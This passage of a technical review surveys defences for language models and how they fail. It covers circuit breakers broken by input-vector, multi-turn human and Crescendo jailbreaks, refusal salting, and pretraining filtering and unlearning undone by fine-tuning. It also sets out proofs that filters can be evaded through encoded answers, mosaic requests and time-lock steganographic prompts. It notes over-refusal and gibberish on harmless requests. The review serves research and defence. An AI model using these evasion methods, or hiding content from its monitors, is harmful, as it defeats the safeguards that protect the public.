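| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against adversarial suffixes did slightly better than circuit breakers on suffix attacks, 7.8% of which succeeded, but its average attack success rate over all ten settings was 31.7%. Circuit breakers protected against a much wider range of attacks. They also did better than a probe that only read the activations, though a more complex probe came fairly close.

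The benchmark scores barely changed, but the models refused more requests from real users. The refusal rate on a sample of chatbot conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Llama's increase of four percentage points is about ten times the increase from Anthropic's first practical classifiers, although the two tests used different conversations.

Protection also depended on which harms the training set covered. When the researchers trained on one category at a time, the model resisted requests in that category well, but training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms. A developer who uses circuit breakers has to anticipate the kinds of harmful answer, but not every attack. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message.

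### Human testers and adaptive attacks

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) presented the first serious challenge. It improved the attack that edits the model's input vectors, which had succeeded on 15.7% and 9.6% of requests against the two models in the original tests. The improved attack succeeded on 100% of requests against both models when 20 answers were generated per request and only one had to be harmful. With a single answer per request, it succeeded on 57.2% and 51.7%. Attackers need the model's weights to edit input vectors, so the result mainly concerns open models. The same attack also broke three models without circuit breakers.

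People using an ordinary chat interface also jailbroke models with circuit breakers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers and let up to three of them try each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each. The testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. A successful jailbreak took 13.9 minutes on average. The testers also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other controls, although Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of zero for almost every attack on it.

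The testers' comments suggest why. Several noticed that certain words triggered the gibberish, so they could often get past the defence by using other terms for the same things. One complained that the defence also ruined responses to legitimate requests on the same subject, and another that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. The activations that the training had changed apparently still depended partly on wording, which the defence was supposed to make irrelevant.

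The effectiveness of circuit breakers also depends on the conversation before the answer. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated versions of Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. This figure is approximate because the automated judge sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a success.

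To find out why, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of harmful and harmless answers in single-turn conversations, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. They then took the final answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how many earlier turns the model saw. The classifier generally labelled fewer of an answer's tokens harmful when the model saw more of the conversation, even though the answer's words stayed the same. When the same words followed a plain harmful request, their activations looked much more like those of harmful answers.

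Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that each harmless-looking turn keeps the model's internal state in a "benign" region, where circuit breakers don't trigger. Putting the whole conversation into one user message made almost no difference. The role markers seemed to matter much less than the text, as in Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion.

By late 2025, Nasr and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack circuit breakers adaptively, and it succeeded on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Bailey and colleagues got past several defences that monitor activations, much as Zhang and colleagues got past the detector HiddenDetect.

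### Sharper boundaries and less gibberish

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defences of this kind turn answers to harmless requests into gibberish. On OR-Bench, a test built to provoke needless refusals, Llama 3 with circuit breakers produced gibberish in 77% of its answers to harmless requests, and Mistral in 22.1%. The problem did not show up in the MT-Bench scores. A toxicologist would notice it within minutes, but a general benchmark can easily miss it if few of its questions come near a dangerous subject.

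Several successors try to draw the boundary between safe and unsafe states more precisely. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes RepBend, which pushes activations away from unsafe states and towards safe ones. *X-Boundary* (2025) explicitly separates harmful states from the nearby states of safe requests, so the model refuses fewer harmless questions. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn attacks, X-Boundary lowered the success rate of single attempts against Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 18.1%, though the attacks weren't adapted to X-Boundary.

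AnchorRep addresses attacks developed on an open model and then used on a different one. Two models are similar in this context if prompts with nearby activations in one also have nearby activations in the other. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a family of models such as Llama, attacks transferred more often between more similar models. Between families, the correlation was weakly negative, so similarity can't fully explain transfer.

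They trained each protected model to make this pattern as different as possible from another model's for harmful prompts. Other parts of the loss kept its answers to harmless prompts intact and moved harmful prompts towards a refusal direction. The training used only 30 harmful prompts and took at most half an hour on one graphics processor. They tried 2,000 adversarial suffix prompts, most of them developed on other models, against each of five protected models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded, compared with 36% on unprotected Mistral. None of the protected models produced gibberish on the harmless test.

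Changing the activations made borrowed attacks much less effective, but it did less to stop new attacks developed directly against the protected models. An automated attack that rewords the request succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama 3 with AnchorRep, compared with 50% without it. Attacks on the input vectors succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests against the two largest protected models.

### Salting the refusal direction

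Salting also targets borrowed attacks and takes its name from password security. Websites usually store a scrambled version of each password. If many sites scramble passwords in the same way, a thief can compute one table of millions of common passwords and their scrambled versions, then use it on all those sites. A salt is a random value that the site mixes into each password before scrambling it, which makes the table useless.

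Chatbots built on the same open model have a similar weakness, since a jailbreak that works on one may work on all of them. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes a remedy that researchers at the security company Sophos presented in 2025. They calculate the refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method, then fine-tune the model with a penalty that increases the more closely its activations on harmful prompts align with that direction. The model therefore learns to refuse with different activations. In their experiments, the researchers applied the penalty at layers 16 to 20, where refusals followed the original direction most closely.

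They tested salting on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B with 300 adversarial suffix prompts per model, all of which worked on the original model. After salting, only 2.75% worked on Llama and 1.35% on Vicuna. When Llama was given ordinary fine-tuning or a different system prompt instead, about 40% to 60% of the attacks still worked. The salted models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't measurably change. Vörös suspects that salting roughly reverses the refusal direction, so the old suffixes now push the model towards refusing.

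The comparison with passwords is imperfect because a password salt can take an enormous number of random values, whereas this training only moves the model away from one known direction. The researchers report results for one salted version of each model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attack built on one company's salted copy would fail on another's. They also didn't develop new attacks against the salted models. An attacker who can send a salted chatbot many queries could search for a suffix that works, and one with its weights could calculate the new refusal direction.

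### Measured protection without a bound

All of these methods give measured protection, the weakest of the three kinds of guarantee. The circuit breaker loss covers only the examples in its training set. Even a loss of zero on all of them wouldn't limit the activations that an unfamiliar conversation could produce, and Crescendo succeeds with such conversations. More tests can't establish a limit either, because a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

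Circuit breakers also leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, whereas a developer who removes it from the training data tries to prevent the model from ever learning it. Circuit breakers remove only some of the internal states through which the model can express what it knows, and each successful attack used a state that remained.

A company that runs the model on its own servers may still find the protection worthwhile. The training happens once and adds no computation to each answer, and the company can combine it with classifiers and account bans. People who download an open model don't face those safeguards and can test new attacks on their own computers for as long as they like.

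## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Models learn most of their facts in the first stage of training, so if a developer removes the documents on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model should know little about it, leaving little for a jailbreak to extract. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its 2025 study, points out that a model that never refuses questions about bombs is still unlikely to help anyone make one if it doesn't know how. In small and medium-sized models, this filtering has resisted tampering much better than safeguards that developers add later. There is little public evidence about the largest models.

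### A two-stage filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. The researchers studied "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts close to the dangerous subject but fairly harmless in themselves. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts.

Their filter has two stages:

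1. A blocklist. A language model read scientific papers on the proxy subjects and listed technical terms that rarely appear in general text. Software then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks.
2. A classifier. Documents with two or more of the terms went to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated how likely each one was to contain proxy knowledge, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold.

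Nearly all the examples of proxy knowledge were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear online in many other forms. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those too.

The filter also used a very low threshold, 0.0105, so it removed even documents that the classifier considered almost 99% likely to be harmless. This removed about 5% of the documents for the last part of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model.

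### Scores with and without the filtered text

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach that total.

WMDP-Bio was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that doesn't show the model the options together and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The table shows the results, with general ability averaged over four tests of knowledge, common sense and comprehension.

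| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added late in training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Models trained on filtered data did about as well as random guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options. They still beat guessing on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because some dangerous knowledge got through the filter or because the options contained clues. Filtering barely changed the models' general ability.

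### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing material. They trained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the proxy subjects. Earlier safeguards for open models had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the whole attack, withstanding more than ten times as much training as circuit breakers and a related method could. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

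The attack was still small by an AI developer's standards, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors and using roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think collecting good text on a truly dangerous subject may be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, though that figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

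The researchers also tried adding false information. They had a model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then trained filtered models on the altered papers, which often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit clues in the test.

### Why unlearning often fails

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, usually by training it to do badly on a chosen subject. This is far cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge often comes back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and tested them on others. They measured

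recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The rate was above 88% for facts the models had learned in their original training. The test facts weren't in the retraining text, so the models must have kept most of them in some form. Deeb and Roger conclude that unlearning had mostly hidden the information.

Recovery can also be very quick. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports attacks that used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples to recover more than 30 percentage points on WMDP from every leading unlearning method that had kept the model useful. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of the WMDP-Bio performance returned after 200 steps. That study also suggests that companies that let customers fine-tune a model on company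 servers can reapply the unlearning after each customer's training, which takes little compute.

Newer methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that most methods change the dominant directions in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores, and proposes changing the minor ones instead. In a test reported in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters answered 26% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly after standard unlearning, about the same as guessing. Retraining on 60 samples raised its score to 63%. When the researchers combined unlearning with their new method, retraining raised the score to only 36%.

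An unlearned model that regains knowledge after fine-tuning may have learned it again rather than retained it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning can introduce knowledge of the removed subject even to a model that never saw it. Models trained on filtered data are therefore a useful control. If an unlearned model learns the subject much faster than a filtered one under the same fine-tuning, it probably retained some of the knowledge.

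Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with unlearning, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text each model needed to match one trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with their strictest filter needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with a leading unlearning method.

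### Filtering single words

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, which can discard a long, useful article because of one paragraph. Rathi and Radford's classifier labels each token, so the filter can hide a few medical phrases and keep the rest. In the strictest version, a blank marker replaces each medical token, and the model isn't trained to predict the hidden text. In a milder version, the medical tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

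The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability took about 30 times as much computation with document filtering as without filtering, and more than 7,000 times as much with the strictest token filter. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

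Rathi and Radford also checked whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. A model trained with the strictest token filter learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Does filtering work in larger models?

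Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion. They suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general patterns of language, which a filtered model can learn too. Larger models gain more from specialised text, so they lose more when it is filtered out.

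Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. There was no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 50% of the advantage on multiple-choice questions, though the two teams used different models and questions.

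The largest model with published results is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI filtered its training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

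This result is discouraging and comes from a model far larger than the others, but the experiment mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data. Half of a large collection may still contain most of the important facts, often several times over. The two models may also have differed in other ways. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering may be sensitive to how developers carry it out, and complain that developers seldom publish how much data they remove. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training.

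The favourable trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that filtering misses.

### A classifier nobody is probing

A data filter is a classifier, much like the ones that check Claude's prompts and answers. Chen and colleagues also trained theirs from a written constitution. But a data filter runs before the model exists, on documents that people mostly wrote for other reasons, so an attacker can't send it hundreds of thousands of variations and see which ones get through. Someone could publish text written to evade the filter, but they would have to do it before training and would get no feedback on each attempt.

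False alarms also do less harm in a data filter than in a chat filter, because hundreds of millions of other documents remain, many of which may cover the same subjects. This is why O'Brien and colleagues could use such a low threshold. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if it removes text aggressively and the model is large enough to learn the permitted subjects from what remains. However, aggressive filtering made their models somewhat worse at everything.

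Documents that a data filter misses are harder to deal with. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within weeks of the Amazon report, but a developer may not discover that a data filter has failed until the end of a long training run. Casper and colleagues point out that fixing the failure could mean retraining the model from scratch.

A filter may fail even when its classifier does well in tests. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the filter failed because real web pages differed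 too much from the documents used to test the classifier.

### Text in the prompt and clues in permitted text

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract of the right paper. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself.

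Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely stopped them from using the abstracts. The combination also resisted several other attacks better than either defence alone. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool gives an attacker limited extra help, since the attacker could search for the same papers. This is less reassuring if the model can explain a paper that the attacker wouldn't understand. Rathi and Radford think filtering has some benefit for detection, because a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject. A classifier given this reasoning has much more evidence than one given only a short question.

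A model may also work out some of what the developer removed. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in English documents. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in the same way from text that a filter has approved. Related text can, however, make the missing knowledge easier to recover. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used only brief fine-tuning to partly restore knowledge about viruses that the developers of a genome model had left out.

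### Knowledge that scientists need

A bioweapons filter removes much of the knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and the filtered model can't give it to them however carefully the provider has checked their identity. The loss can include even basic knowledge of a subject. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of their models' training data, one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filter had worked as intended, but the model would be useless to a doctor.

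A provider could train one model for the public and another for approved scientists, at roughly twice the cost. Rathi and Radford suggest reducing that cost by training the filtered model first and then teaching a copy the missing material. Because a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting it consult a database of sensitive papers only when it is working for a trusted user.

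Roland and colleagues propose a model with removable parts, which they call GRAM. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared part of the network learns from them only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in its module. If *E*₁ is the shared part of a layer and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, the output for an input *h* is

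*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where each *m* is 1 if the provider switches that module on and 0 if it doesn't. With four modules, one training run produces a model with 16 possible settings.

In a model with 800 million parameters, switching off a GRAM module removed a subject about as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training documents had no subject labels, as may happen when a classifier misses many relevant documents. The filtered model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the computation, while the GRAM model did only as well as one trained with 60%.

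Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" compared with GRAM. But Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues also haven't tested whether the separation persists through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

### Facts and general skills

Filtering seems better at removing specialised facts than at preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. Their explanation is that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. But a specific scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so a filter has a realistic chance of removing it. The *International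 AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Filtering is particularly difficult for programming. A model that can read code and fix its faults already has much of what it needs to find vulnerabilities, even if a developer removes articles about known attacks. Removing enough text to prevent this would probably make the model bad at programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive work.

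Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, but they measured success by how badly the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers. A model could do poorly on that test and still be able to find a flaw in a program.

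## What has been proved about filters and about models

Experiments can't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, so some researchers have looked for proofs. They have proved that no filter can judge every possible text correctly, and that a model with even a slight tendency to misbehave can be vulnerable to the right prompt. Other theorems favour the defender. One guarantees that a filter will still catch a request after an attacker adds a few words to it. Each proof depends on assumptions that many real systems don't meet.

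### Why no filter can judge every program

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter can judge the meaning of every text, because a prompt or an answer can contain a computer program. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

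The usual proof works by contradiction. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would delete a user's files. Take any harmless program *Q*, and write a new program that runs *Q* and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if *Q* finishes, so the filter could be used to tell whether *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the filter can't exist.

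Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real filters read texts of limited length. They still take it as a warning, because even specialists in computer viruses find it hard to establish what a program does. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't analyse. Such a filter might be safe, but it would frustrate programmers by blocking harmless programs too.

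### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It counts a forbidden answer as still forbidden when the model writes it in a code that the user can undo. The researchers assume that the model can follow any instructions for encoding its answer, and that the filter reads only the answer and has no information about which codes the user knows.

A forbidden answer can be encoded as any permitted answer. For example, "The weather is lovely today" could stand for the shop's discount code. The filter can't rule this out for any answer, so it has to block everything or allow everything.

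The proof requires only that a suitable code exists, and many such codes would be useless to an attacker. For example, an attacker who has a codebook pairing the sentence about the weather with the right discount code already has the discount code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would usually need a cipher that works on answers the attacker hasn't seen. Ordinary encryption does this, but its output looks like gibberish, which a filter could block.

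The researchers also accept that this theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt together with the answer. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both, so it can look for the instructions that set up the code.

### Harmless parts of a forbidden whole

Some attackers don't need a disguise. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, a user asks for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and then puts them together. The forbidden text *w* is

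*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ),

where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are permitted parts and *S* is the structure that joins them. A filter that judges each conversation separately can be right about every part and still fail to protect the whole.

Suppose the shop leaves its eight-character discount code in the system prompt and blocks any reply that contains it. If the bot answers truthfully, a customer could get the code by asking for one character in each of eight conversations. Even if the filter allowed only the replies "yes" and "no", the customer could ask whether the code is in the first half of a list of all 36^8 possibilities, keep halving what remains, and have the code after at most 42 answers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can fully prevent this kind of leak only by allowing a single reply.

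Splitting a request into harmless-looking steps also weakens the protection that comes from an attacker needing many answers. If each of ten steps got through 99% of the time, all ten would get through about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% in Sharma and colleagues' illustration.

The attacker has to know the structure, though, which is often the hard part. Someone who knows which 20 ordinary chemistry questions to ask, and how the answers fit together, already has much of the expertise they want from the model. Glukhov and colleagues think the risk needs judging case by case. It is probably greatest when the structure is public and the parts are merely laborious to produce.

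A stateful monitor could try to link the parts, but Sun and colleagues' work on unlinkable accounts suggests that this becomes very difficult when each part comes from a different account.

### Prompts that a weaker filter can't read

Most filters are much smaller than the model they protect, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need checking. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can recognise harmful prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

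The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The sender picks two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which means squaring *r* *t* times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without *p* and *q* has to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help.

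The sender can shorten the calculation by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2^4 = 16. A solver who knew only that *n* = 77 would need ten squarings to reach it. Because 77 is easy to factor, real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits.

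In the proof, a harmful request gets past the filter in four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the request with the solution. The result is a string that looks random.
2. The attacker has a small language model write an innocent message, but uses this string in place of the random numbers that would normally decide between possible words.
3. The filter reads an ordinary-looking message. To find anything wrong with it, the filter would have to solve the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
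4. The large model recovers the string from the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The second step works because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If "Hello" and "Hi" are equally likely openings, one random bit decides between them, and a reader who knows the probabilities can recover the bit from the word. A long message can carry hundreds of bits this way. Since the encrypted request looks random, the message looks like any other the small model might have written.

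For this proof, Ball and colleagues modify an existing large model so that it can decode and solve such puzzles, while leaving its behaviour on nearly all innocent prompts unchanged. They acknowledge that the result may seem contrived, and they don't show that ordinary training would produce such a decoder. But they point to a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that also seemed contrived until a thief used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

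The theorem is most relevant to a company that has to filter a model it doesn't trust. Someone could have hidden a decoder in the model, and tests on ordinary prompts probably wouldn't reveal it. A developer that trained its own model has less reason to worry about this attack.

The theorem also applies only to filters much weaker than the model. If the model can do roughly *t* steps, the filter must be limited to far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps, for some *ε* between 0 and 1. If *ε* were 1/2 and the model could do a trillion steps, the filter would be limited to well under a million. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power might therefore be too strong for the theorem to cover.

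The theorem also does not cover filters that can read the model's internals while it runs. Anthropic's probe reads Claude's activations, so it could in principle detect a harmful request after Claude had decrypted it.

Ball and colleagues also prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the attacker encrypts the request with the model's public key, even a filter more powerful than the model can't find the harmful prompts in any practical amount of time. The model has to cooperate with the attacker for this to work. Another theorem extends the result to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

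The theorem about output filters also covers filters more powerful than the model, but its definition of harm is unusual. An answer counts as harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. In the main version, the puzzle takes so long to solve that a person who wanted weapon instructions couldn't read them either. An easier puzzle would let that person read the instructions, but it would defeat only weaker filters.

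### Do the 2026 results break the assumptions?

Ball and colleagues' main theorems all assume that certain problems are hard to solve, and several results in 2026 showed that some problems are easier than experts had believed. The most striking was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Anthropic and OpenAI both posted refutations in October, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* reports a simpler one a month later.

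The refutation doesn't seem to undermine the theorems about filters. Ball and colleagues assume that repeated squaring has no fast shortcut, or that secure encryption exists, and neither assumption requires satisfiability to take exponential time. Cryptographers already use longer numbers to compensate for factoring methods that take less than exponential time.

As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation doesn't prove that P equals NP. Such a proof would be far more serious, because every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve, and nearly all modern encryption would fail.

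Progress in factoring is more directly relevant, because anyone who can factor *n* can take the sender's shortcut. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, reports that Eric Lu factored the 260-digit challenge number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking a record from February 2020. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an encryption key of this length, 862 bits, is about as secure as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher. An attacker can respond by choosing a longer *n*. The filter would also have to factor a new number for every suspicious message, which is much more work than solving the puzzle by squaring.

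A large quantum computer would break this type of puzzle however long *n* was. Researchers have based other time-lock puzzles on Learning With Errors, a problem that may resist quantum computers. Ball and colleagues proved their main theorem only for the factoring-based puzzle and left open whether it extends to the others.

### Drawing out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, making harmful answers rare through safety training gives surprisingly little protection against prompts that bring them out.

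They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

*P*(*s*) = *α* × *P*₋(*s*) + (1 − *α*) × *P*₊(*s*).

Here *P*(*s*) is the probability that the model produces the text *s* without a prompt, *P*₋(*s*) and *P*₊(*s*) are the probabilities that the bad and good sources produce it, and *α* is the weight of the bad source. The sources can be pictured as different kinds of writing in the training data, such as insulting forum posts and polite letters. They need not be separate parts of the network.

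A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model continues like the bad source are

*α*/(1 − *α*) × *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*).

If the bad source is much more likely than the good one to write the prompt, the odds that the bad source wrote it go up. After several insults in a row, for example, a model should assign a higher probability to another insult.

For the theorem to hold, the sources must stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Suppose the bad source keeps writing sentences. It is *β*-distinguishable from the good source if, at every point, the average value of

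log [*P*₋(next sentence | text so far) / *P*₊(next sentence | text so far)]

is greater than *β*. Each new sentence then typically multiplies the odds by at least about *e*^*β*. The bad source must also keep behaving badly whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and require the bad source's average score to be no higher than some negative number *γ*.

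Under these conditions, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below *γ* + *ε*, for any positive *ε*. Its length in sentences is

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4).

If *α* is one in a million, *β* is 5 and *ε* is 0.01, four sentences are enough. If each sentence multiplies the odds by *e*^5, or about 148, four raise them from one in a million to about 485 to one. If further training made the bad source a million times rarer, the required length would rise only to seven sentences.

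Several common defences also only force the attacker to write a longer prompt. A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the developer generates 100 answers and picks the best, the attacker needs about one more sentence when *β* is 5. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good source, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

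Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract an actual bad source from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used its sentences as prompts. Their estimates of *α* and *β* predicted that the original model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. The estimated *β* was about five times as high as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

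Disagreeable remarks are very different from weapon instructions. The theorem covers only the next sentence, although Wolf and colleagues say they could extend it to longer passages. The formula also describes a prompt drawn from the bad source, and a real attacker can't draw prompts from that source. Using a badly behaved copy of the model as a substitute worked well in their test, but it required the model's weights.

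### Why zero probability is different

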